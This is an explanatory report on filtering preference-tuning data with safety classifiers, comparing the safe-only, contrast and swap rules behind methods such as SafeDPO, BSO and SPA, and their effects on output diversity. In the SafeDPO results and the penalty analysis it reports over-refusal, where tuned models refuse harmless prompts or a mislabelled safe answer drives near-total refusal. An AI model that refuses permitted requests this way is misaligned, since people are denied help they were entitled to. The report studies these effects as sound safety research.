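# Filtering preference data with a safety classifier: effects on diversity, measured safety and refusals

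## Background: preference pairs, safety classifiers and output diversity

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Developers assemble preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response), and adjust the model to favour responses like the chosen ones. Pretraining on a large body of text comes first and produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at answering requests. Further training to follow instructions turns it into an instruct model, and preference tuning is usually part of that further training or follows it.

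Preference pairs shape what a model learns to prefer, so developers have reason to keep dangerous material out of them. They can use a safety classifier, a model that labels each response as safe or unsafe given its prompt. A safety gate then uses those labels to admit, drop or reorder the data before training. Removing unsafe responses this way may also reduce the harmless variety in the tuned model's output. Such a loss would be easy to miss because each response can still be good on its own. It shows only when someone gives the model the same request many times and keeps getting the same idea. Few experiments isolate the gate's effect, so much of the argument has to rely on how the pairs, the training loss and the classifier work.

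### How developers make a preference pair

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and samples from them, so one prompt can yield many different responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced the training method DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) sample two responses per prompt and have human labellers pick the one they prefer. Human judgements are slow and expensive, so they are often replaced by a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample N responses to a prompt, score each with the reward model, and label the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

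With sixteen samples and one pair per prompt, this leaves fourteen responses out of the training set even without a safety gate. If several equally good answers are near the top of the ranking, only one becomes the chosen response and the rest don't contribute to the training loss, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out in motivating their own method. A safety gate can act on the pool of candidates before scoring or on the finished pairs afterwards.

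### The DPO loss and what one update does

DPO trains on the finished pairs directly. Its loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_c)-\log\rho(y_r)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of preference pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, assigns it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is above 1 when the model in training gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does. The logistic function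 $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference during training.

The formula comes out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a reward model $r$ and then maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

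$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to solve for the reward, which equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt-only term cancels. The expression left inside the logarithm is the probability of the labeller's preference according to the model in training.

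At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on any pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. Suppose, for example, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The loss on that pair falls to about 0.626.

A single update pushes the parameters in the direction that raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The push is large when the model still ranks the two the wrong way round relative to the reference, and it shrinks as the margin grows. The loss depends only on the margin, so if the probability of the chosen response had halved while that of the rejected response fell to an eighth, the loss would still be 0.626, and the lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras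 (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list this effect, known as likelihood displacement, among the ways DPO can shift probability to unintended outputs.

A response that appears in no preference pair has no term in the loss. If a safety gate blocks a response, training therefore cannot directly push its probability up by using it as the chosen response, or down by using it as the rejected one. Its probability can still change, because the remaining pairs update parameters that all responses share, but the loss formula alone does not determine how.

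### What a safety classifier receives and returns

Llama Guard, built at Meta (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), is a typical safety classifier, a language model tuned to judge text. Its input consists of guidelines that number the categories of harm and describe what is and is not acceptable in each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply is unsafe even though the question is safe, so a filter on responses has to consider more than the topic of the prompt.

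*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) uses a simpler set-up, in which a general-purpose model receives a one-sentence definition of unsafe content, a few examples, the prompt and the response, and answers "Yes" (safe) or "No" (unsafe). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. The classifier also reports separately whether a response is a refusal. Without that information, a filter that uses only a safe-or-unsafe label can treat a polite refusal and a useful, harmless answer the same way.

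A safety classifier's label is often based on a score. In Llama Guard, the score is the probability of the first word of the verdict. The classifier labels a response unsafe if its estimated probability of being unsafe reaches a threshold $\tau$. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on building such classifiers, uses 0.5 as the standard threshold and notes that the best value depends on the ratio of unsafe to safe cases, which is often unknown in practice. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a system that screens Bangla prompts rather than responses. It refuses prompts with an unsafe score of 0.43 or above, a threshold chosen to balance catching unsafe prompts against blocking safe ones. Its developers keep a second threshold of 0.35 for uses where missing an unsafe prompt matters more. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice between a strict mode that counts controversial content as unsafe and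 a loose mode that counts it as safe.

At any threshold $\tau$, the classifier can block a safe response (a false positive) or pass an unsafe one (a false negative). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, separately reports the false positive rate, which is the share of safe items that the classifier blocks, and the false negative rate, which is the share of unsafe items that it passes. For a fixed classifier, lowering $\tau$ can only reduce false negatives and increase false positives.

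Blocked safe responses matter most for diversity. Safety discussions tend to focus instead on unsafe responses that slip through, but blocked safe responses can make up most of what a gate removes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate responses are unsafe, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% (again, invented figures). The gate blocks 180 unsafe responses and 490 safe ones. The acceptance rate (the share of candidates that pass) is 93%, yet almost three quarters of the discarded responses were harmless. If those 490 were spread at random across prompts and answers, losing them would thin the data slightly, but if they were concentrated in one kind of answer, the gate could remove that kind altogether.

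Both errors also depend on the policy that defines the right label, and policies differ. Under the guidelines of Inan and colleagues, any reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate if it does not link to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". A gate that enforces this rule is correct to block a warm reply without a link, but a developer with another policy would count the same decision as a false positive. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes such conflicts between classifiers, and between the datasets used to train and test them, as a general problem. These conflicts can affect both filtering and evaluation, because developers often use the same classifier's labels to report what share of the tuned model's responses is safe.

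### Output diversity for one prompt and across prompts

In this report, output diversity means how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other when someone samples it repeatedly. Responses can also vary across prompts, and a model can easily have one kind of variety without the other. For example, a model that always names boxing when asked for a combat sport and always names Nairobi when asked for an African capital has no diversity on either prompt, yet its answers cover different subjects.

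Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, formally define diversity per prompt and diversity across prompts. Let $D$ be any measure that takes a set of texts and returns a number, and let $O_i$ be the set of $K$ responses that the model gives to prompt $i$ out of $N$. Diversity per prompt is the average $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D(O_i)$. Diversity across prompts is $D$ applied once to a set containing a single response from each prompt. The distinction also applies to training data, since 10,000 preference pairs on 10,000 subjects can be diverse across prompts but contain only one kind of answer to each. Filtering with a safety classifier can reduce either kind of diversity, by removing whole prompts or by removing particular answers to the prompts that remain.

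Four measures of $D$ are common enough to need definitions.

**distinct_k**, introduced in *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), is the number of meaningfully different answers among k samples. Two responses count as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. A classifier trained on human-annotated pairs compares each new response with one member of every existing group, and the response joins the first group that matches or starts a new one. Classifier errors can therefore make the count wrong.

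**One minus embedding similarity** uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The metric is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of responses, so it is near 0 when the responses mean much the same thing. Samuel and colleagues also score the marginal diversity of a single response, which is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other response in the pool.

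**Distinct n-grams** measures only wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. *ReviewAgents* (2025), a paper on machine-written peer reviews, defines the measure as the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Longer texts repeat more n-grams, which lowers the ratio, so Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. use a corrected version that divides by the number of different n-grams expected in a random draw of the same length.

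**Self-BLEU** has a reversed scale, so a higher value means less diversity. BLEU scores the overlap in wording between a text and one or more reference texts. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed scoring each generated text against all the others and averaging the results. The reversed scale often causes confusion, and *ReviewAgents* reports an inverted form in which a higher value means more diversity.

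Samuel and colleagues use the prompt "Name one style of combat sports" as an example. Suppose a model answers it ten times, always in one word, with "Boxing" nine times and "Judo" once. The table shows how the measures behave in this invented case and two others. The values use an assumed similarity of 1 between identical answers and 0.5 between different sports, and the two word-based measures are computed on single words.

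| Measure | Nine boxing, one judo | Five boxing, five judo | Ten different sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct_10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One minus mean embedding similarity | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Distinct n-grams (n = 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU (higher = less diverse) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All four measures rank the third case as the most varied. They rank the first two differently. An even split between boxing and judo is surely more varied than a nine-to-one split, but distinct_10 is 2 for both, because it counts kinds of answer and ignores how often each occurs. Self-BLEU ranks the even split as less diverse, because every answer in it matches another, whereas the single "Judo" in the nine-to-one split matches none. Only the embedding measure ranks the even split as more diverse.

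Word-based diversity scores also depend on phrasing. If the model put the same ten answers in the sentence "One style of combat sports is boxing" (or judo), distinct 1-grams would drop from 0.20 to 0.11. The correction for length would hardly help, because seventy words drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would contain almost no repeats. Nine differently worded sentences about boxing would raise the word-based scores, while distinct_10 ought to stay at 2. Zhang and colleagues designed their measure because overlap in wording and similarity of embeddings can both count a paraphrase as a new idea, or miss a difference that matters to the user. Sampling settings also affect the scores. A distinct_10 from ten samples is not comparable with a count from sixteen, and a higher temperature, which makes the model pick less likely words more often, tends to raise most of these numbers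 without any change in the model's training.

A sensible safety classifier would label all ten of these answers safe. A model can therefore answer "boxing" nine times out of ten even if its gate never blocked an answer to this prompt. The cause would then be the choice of pairs, the loss or an earlier stage of training. The gate could be the cause if it blocked harmless answers. For example, eskrima, the Filipino art of fighting with sticks and blades, is as harmless an answer as judo, but a classifier that reacts to any mention of blades might block it every time.

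## How a safety classifier decides which pairs enter training

When a classifier labels a response unsafe, a developer can remove the response from the preference data or keep it as an example of what to avoid. Published methods use at least three rules for this, which can produce very different training sets from the same labels.

Suppose someone asks "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" and a model gives four responses. The example and its numbers are invented.

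| Response | Classifier's label | Helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sedative: hide a sedative in the dog's food | Unsafe | 3 |
| Diary: record the noise, then talk to the neighbour and the council | Safe | 2 |
| Threat: threaten the neighbour | Unsafe | 1 |
| Refusal: "I can't help with that" | Safe | 0 |

The reward measures only helpfulness, so the sedative comes top because it would probably work.

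### Three rules applied to the same responses

The safe-only rule drops every unsafe response before pairing. The contrast rule keeps a pair only if the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. The swap rule exchanges the two labels if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, drops the pair if both are unsafe, and leaves all other pairs alone. Four responses make six possible pairs:

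| Pair as ranked by helpfulness | Safe-only rule | Contrast rule | Swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedative over diary | Dropped | Dropped | Reversed |
| Sedative over threat | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Sedative over refusal | Dropped | Dropped | Reversed |
| Diary over threat | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Diary over refusal | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Threat over refusal | Dropped | Dropped | Reversed |

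Under the safe-only rule, the model learns to prefer the diary to the refusal. No pair contains the sedative or the threat, so training cannot directly make them less likely. The data therefore contains nothing to correct an unsafe model, though a model that was already safe may well stay safe. ReDiPO, a training method meant to restore output diversity, uses this rule to filter its candidates.

The contrast rule puts an unsafe response on the losing side of every pair, so every update lowers the probability of unsafe text relative to safe text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses the rule to clean two public datasets. The drawback is that no pair compares two safe responses, so the model is not directly trained to prefer the better of two safe answers. In the example, the rule also discards every pair in which the unsafe answer was more helpful.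 If labellers had ranked the responses by safety instead, all four pairs that mix a safe and an unsafe response would have passed.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the swap rule, which recovers those lost pairs by reversing them. The rule keeps five of the six pairs here, including examples of unsafe text to avoid and a comparison between two safe answers. The refusal is the least helpful response, but it wins two of the five pairs because, under a safe-or-unsafe label, any safe response beats any unsafe one.

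Including unsafe text as the rejected response in a pair doesn't guarantee that the model learns to avoid it. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that models learn unevenly from the preferred and rejected responses, and that this weakens their safety.

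### Why a large safety penalty reverses some pairs and removes others

The swap rule may look like a convenient trick, but it follows (mostly) from a simple change to the reward. Let $s$ be 1 if response $y$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. The ideal policy then has the same form as in ordinary preference tuning, with the penalised reward in place of $r$:

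$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{(r-Cs)/\beta}$$

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, divide this expression for one response by the same expression for another. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{-C\,(s_1-s_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

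The last factor equals 1 when the two responses have the same label, so the penalty matters only for mixed pairs. The sedative and the diary have rewards of 3 and 2. With no penalty, the Bradley–Terry model gives the sedative a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of winning. At $C=1$ each response has a 50% chance. At $C=5$ the sedative wins with probability $\sigma(-4)$, or about 2%. Once $C$ exceeds the largest helpfulness advantage of any unsafe response over a safe one (3 in this example), the safe response is more likely to win in every mixed pair. As $C$ grows further, the safe response becomes almost certain to win, and swapping the labels has the same effect.

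When both responses are unsafe, the penalties cancel, so the sedative is still preferred to the threat 88% of the time for any value of $C$. Any reason to drop this pair must therefore come from the ideal policy's probabilities. The table below assumes that $\beta = 1$ and that the reference model gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%.

| Response | No penalty | $C=5$ | $C=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
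| Sedative | 64.4% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Diary | 23.7% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Threat | 8.7% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Refusal | 3.2% | 11.7% | 11.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that ranking two responses that both have almost no probability gives the model no useful signal. A more practical reason to drop the pair is that neither probability is close to zero at the start of training, so DPO would use the pair to push the model towards the sedative.

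Kim and colleagues work with the limit in which the penalty is infinite and unsafe responses have zero probability. They also prove how large a finite penalty has to be. Suppose the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least $\delta$ on every prompt, and the developer will accept a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ for unsafe ones. It is then enough that

$$C\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

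In the example, rewards span 3 points and half of the reference model's probability is on safe responses, so a penalty of 7.6 guarantees at most 1% unsafe output. Kim and colleagues call the assumption about $\delta$ mild because a refusal is always available as a safe response. That's true, but it means a model that always refuses some prompts can satisfy the guarantee.

The same formula implies that, in theory, a gate with perfect labels should not narrow the range of safe answers, because the penalty doesn't change their relative probabilities. The diary is 7.4 times as likely as the refusal in every column of the table. But if the classifier mistakenly labels the diary unsafe, the ideal policy at $C=10$ refuses 99.9% of the time, because a large penalty suppresses a mislabeled harmless answer as strongly as a dangerous one.

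### From the penalty to the SafeDPO and BSO losses

Putting a very large $C$ directly into the loss causes numerical trouble, because the factor that contains it either explodes or vanishes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let the swaps and drops stand in for the large penalty and keep a moderate one in the loss. SafeDPO has the same structure. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_c)-\log\rho(y_r)\big]-\Delta\,(s_r-s_c)\Big)$$

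where $\rho$ is again the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the labels of the chosen and rejected responses after any swap. The constant $\Delta$ is a safety margin. It applies only when a safe response beats an unsafe one, and it makes the model open a wider gap before the pair stops pushing on the parameters. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\Delta$ at 10, for example, the push falls to half its maximum only when the log ratios differ by 100. Without a margin, it is at half from the start.

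Kim and colleagues prove that the margin $\Delta$ doesn't change the ideal solution. After the swaps, the safe response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the margin. But in practice, training stops long before that limit, and they found that a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, turns this loss into one member of a family. Nguyen and colleagues rearrange the ratio of ideal probabilities into two quantities that should match. One comes from the data and is the odds that people would find the rejected response more helpful than the chosen one. The other comes from the model:

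$$R_\theta=\left[\frac{\rho(y_r)}{\rho(y_c)}\right]^{\beta}e^{-C(s_c-s_r)}$$

If the two are equal for every pair, the model is the ideal safe policy. Training reduces the mismatch between them, measured by a Bregman divergence, a type of distance that can be built from any strictly convex function. One choice of function gives the loss $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is the SafeDPO loss with $C$ in place of $\Delta$. Nguyen and colleagues see this as justifying the margin, which they consider a heuristic in the original method.

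Other choices change how strongly each pair affects training. Under the SafeDPO loss, a pair's weight is $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, which never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a version with the weight $(R_\theta^{1+\lambda}+R_\theta^{-\lambda})/4$. Both weights are 0.5 when $R_\theta$ is 1, but when $R_\theta$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the SafeDPO weight is 0.9 and theirs is 4.1. With their best penalty, $C=30$, their formula gives a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser a weight of about $10^{15}$ at the start of training, so their cap on the size of each update probably matters a lot.

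### Results from training with the swap rule

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a public dataset with about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, with labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on the dataset and used it as the starting point for SafeDPO and most of the methods they compared it with.

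On the test prompts, the safe-response rate after SafeDPO was about 97% when scored by a separate harm model and 100% when judged by GPT-4. With starting models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the rate stayed between 95.5% and 97.9%. It was high even without a margin, which suggests that the swaps and drops produced most of the safety improvement.

Five human annotators rated responses to 100 test questions. They rated SafeDPO safer than the starting model (0.943 against 0.43) but less helpful (0.499 against 0.868). GPT-4, however, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the methods. Kim and colleagues suspect that a response's safety influences GPT-4's helpfulness ratings.

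The most informative baseline for a safety gate is one that filters without swapping. It removes every pair whose chosen response is unsafe, so in the dog example it would keep the pairs that rank the diary above the threat and above the refusal. Kim and colleagues tested this baseline on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

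| Training data and method | Safe-response rate on unsafe prompts | Over-refusal rate on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without unsafe chosen responses | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on "safer" labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Filtering alone raised the safe-response rate by only 12 percentage points, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough. That seems right for this dataset. A lack of unsafe text to avoid can't explain the result, because the filtered data still contained unsafe rejected responses. The filter removed the pairs in which the unsafe answer was more helpful, whereas SafeDPO reversed them. Those pairs may matter most, because their helpfulness labels train the model towards harm. The comparison doesn't settle this, as SafeDPO also trains on more pairs and can add a margin. None of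 the runs used the safe-only rule.

The over-refusal rates mean that the model refused 31 harmless prompts after SafeDPO and one after filtering. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict constraint, which they say makes the model cautious about anything that looks unsafe. Reversed pairs in which a bare refusal is the preferred response could also contribute, but the researchers didn't test this.

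In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tested SafeDPO independently as part of their case for a competing method. They took base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, trained them to follow instructions, and then tuned them on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. SafeDPO again gave strong safety but with more over-refusal and lower answer quality. Plain DPO, which has no swap or drop step, did the same. In Gemma 2, which they examined more closely, the probability of the chosen responses fell under both methods. Because the loss and the data produced much the same pattern without the swap or drop step, it is harder to attribute either the safety gains or the drawbacks to that step.

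Nguyen and colleagues compared BSO with SafeDPO on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the same 30K dataset. BSO scored higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness and safe-response rate on both models, though the results are plotted without exact scores. They also varied the penalty on the Qwen model from 5 to 50. The best balance was at 30, and the safe-response rate fell from 40 upwards, even though a larger penalty should make the ideal policy safer.

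Nguyen and colleagues then increased $\lambda$, which gives more weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. A value of 0.2 worked best, and at 0.6 and above both helpfulness and safety collapsed. They infer that such pairs are not enough on their own and that pairs with matching labels help keep the model useful. That would be a problem for the contrast rule, which trains only on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. The evidence is indirect, though, because they reduced the weight of the other pairs but never removed them.

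### How much data each rule discards

Kumar and colleagues applied the contrast rule to 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. They used GPT-4o-mini as the safety classifier. Of the 92,840 pairs, 10,931 (11.8%) passed.

The two datasets lost pairs for opposite reasons. The classifier judged 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe. These figures and the other published percentages are enough to calculate how common each type of pair was, and so what the other two rules would have kept.

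| Type of pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | 16.0% | 8.0% | Contrast, swap |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% | Safe-only, swap |
| Unsafe chosen, safe rejected | 0.3% | 1.8% | Swap (after reversal) |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% | None |

On the combined data, the safe-only rule would have kept about 46% of the pairs and the swap rule about 59%. The choice of rule matters much more for HH-RLHF than for PKU-SafeRLHF. With the same classifier and labels, the acceptance rate on HH-RLHF is 8% under the contrast rule and 95% under the swap rule. Most of what the contrast rule discards there is harmless text with no unsafe partner. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each of the three rules discards more than four fifths of the pairs.

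Many chosen responses in a safety dataset can be unsafe because "chosen" there means the safer of the two. Even when both responses are dangerous, one is still the safer unless they are tied. If a labeller judges the threat less bad than the sedative, DPO will raise the probability of threatening the neighbour relative to drugging the dog. A "safe" label is applied to each response separately, so it can rule out both, but it can't rank two safe responses or two unsafe ones. In the XSTest comparison, DPO on "safer" labels reached a safe-response rate of 81.5%, against 100% for SafeDPO, although the two runs differed in other ways too.

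Kumar and colleagues give an example from PKU-SafeRLHF in which a user wants to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The chosen response discusses where to hide the plate, and the rejected one asks whether anything would help. HH-RLHF has a different problem because its labels follow helpfulness. When a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. A classifier could reasonably call both responses safe, since neither reveals an address. The contrast rule would then drop the pair, but the safe-only and swap rules would keep it and train the model to refuse less.

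The classifier's mistakes also affect which pairs enter training. Kumar and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against human labels on 200 responses from their models, half of which it had called safe. The humans disagreed with it on 14 responses, including 13 of the 100 it had called safe, which they labeled unsafe. The share could differ in the training data, but some of the 10,931 chosen responses are probably unsafe.

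Even so, the filtered pairs were effective training data. Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on about 7,400 of them, starting from three models whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. The share of harmful responses, averaged over the models and three benchmarks of harmful requests, fell from about 85% to 23.5%. Over-refusal on XSTest was at most 1.6%, so training against unsafe text doesn't have to make a model refuse harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a model on the unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filtering.

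### Comparing helpfulness only after safety

A gate can also use graded scores. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose Self-Priority Alignment, which gives safety strict priority over helpfulness. The model being trained does all the labelling. It samples several responses to a prompt, scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then uses the samples and scores to write an improved response.

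A filter removes prompts on which these scores look unreliable. It keeps a prompt only if the improved response beats every sample on both scores and the samples' scores vary, but not too widely. No response can beat a sample that already has the top score, so the filter may also remove prompts that the model handles well.

The remaining responses form pairs under a lexicographic rule. The response with the higher harmlessness score is chosen, and helpfulness decides only if those scores are equal. A pair's scores must also differ by a minimum total amount. Training then uses a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with large score gaps.

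Suppose the prompt in the dog example passes the filter and the harmlessness scores are 9 for the refusal, 8 for the diary, 3 for the threat and 1 for the sedative. The refusal now ranks above the diary, because one point of harmlessness outweighs any amount of helpfulness. Under the swap rule, the two tie on safety and the diary wins on helpfulness. Finer safety scores produce fewer ties, so helpfulness determines the ranking of fewer pairs.

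Huang and colleagues define priority alignment as meeting a safety threshold before optimising helpfulness, but their pairing rule only compares scores and sets no minimum for the chosen response. As written, it can admit a pair with two unsafe responses, which the swap rule would drop.

The method improved both harmlessness and helpfulness on the data it was built for. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SafeRLHF prompts and had GPT-4o score the results out of 10. Harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. Without the filter, the scores were slightly lower, at 9.77 and 6.99. On WildGuard, a dataset of risky prompts that the model had not seen in training, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. Training on the same pairs with an ordinary DPO loss gave higher WildGuard scores, at 9.57 and 6.25, so the fall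 in helpfulness seems to come more from the loss than from the rule that selected the pairs.

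## What filtering does to the range of responses in the training data

Of two filters that each remove a fifth of the responses, one might keep nearly all the original variety while the other leaves mostly one kind of answer.

### How a gate can lower or raise diversity

Suppose a developer samples many responses to one prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the share of answer $y$ among them and $a(y)$ the chance that $y$ passes the gate. After filtering, its share is

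$$\pi'(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,a(z)}$$

Filtering conditions the distribution of answers on passing the classifier. An answer's share after filtering is its original share multiplied by its chance of passing, $a$, and divided by the overall acceptance rate, $A$. If every answer has the same chance of passing, $a$ cancels and the shares stay the same, however strict the filter is. The mix changes only when $a$ differs between answers.

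A classifier with a fixed threshold normally gives the same text the same label every time, so $a$ is 0 or 1 for a single response. It can fall between 0 and 1 when $y$ stands for a kind of answer that people can word in many ways, only some of which pass the filter.

A convenient measure of diversity here is the number of effective modes, $e^{H}$, where $H=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$ is the entropy and $\pi(y)$ is the share of answers of kind $y$. Four equally common kinds of answer give 4, and four kinds with uneven shares give less. Unlike distinct_k, this measure accounts for frequency, so nine "boxing" answers and one "judo" count as about 1.4 effective modes, while an even split counts as 2.

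In this invented example, the prompt again asks for a combat sport and the classifier is wary of blades:

| Answer | Share before | Chance of passing | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 50% | 99% | 62.3% |
| Judo | 20% | 90% | 22.6% |
| Eskrima | 15% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Fencing | 15% | 60% | 11.3% |
| **Effective modes** | **3.4** | | **2.7** |

All four answers are harmless, and the filter keeps 79.5% of the responses. But it removes most of the eskrima responses and raises the share of boxing responses, which were already the most common.

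Filtering can also increase the number of effective modes. Suppose that 70% of the answers to the question about the barking dog suggest hiding a sedative in its food, and that three safe answers make up 10% each. These answers have 2.6 effective modes. A gate that removes all the sedative answers and no others leaves three equally common answers, or 3.0 effective modes, even though it discards 70% of the data.

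Differentiating the entropy shows that removing a few examples of one kind of answer raises the number of effective modes if that kind's share of the data is above $e^{-H}$, and lowers it if the share is below. This cut-off is one divided by the current number of effective modes. In the combat sports example it is 29%, so boxing is the only answer for which removing a few examples would make the data more varied. A classifier that mostly blocks unusual answers will therefore tend to narrow the data.

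The gain in the dog example arises partly because the 2.6 includes the sedative. There were three equally common safe answers both before and after the gate. A more useful test of a gate is to compare the diversity of the safe answers before and after filtering. Any fall in that diversity comes from false positives.

### Why a small average loss can hide a large one

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\ln(\pi'/\pi)$ over the filtered data. Under a hard gate, which either passes or blocks each response, the probability of every surviving response goes from $\pi$ to $\pi/A$. The log ratio is therefore the same for all of them, and

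$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=-\ln A$$

An acceptance rate of 98.8% gives a divergence of about 0.012. The contrast rule accepts 11.8% of pairs from the two combined datasets, which gives a divergence of about 2.1 and makes each surviving pair's share of the data 8.5 times as large as before.

The divergence doesn't indicate whether variety went up or down. It is 1.2 for the gate in the dog example, which raised the number of effective modes, and only 0.23 for the combat sports gate, which lowered it. (Measured over the four sports rather than over individual responses, the second figure is 0.08, because grouping ignores what the gate does to the wording within each sport.)

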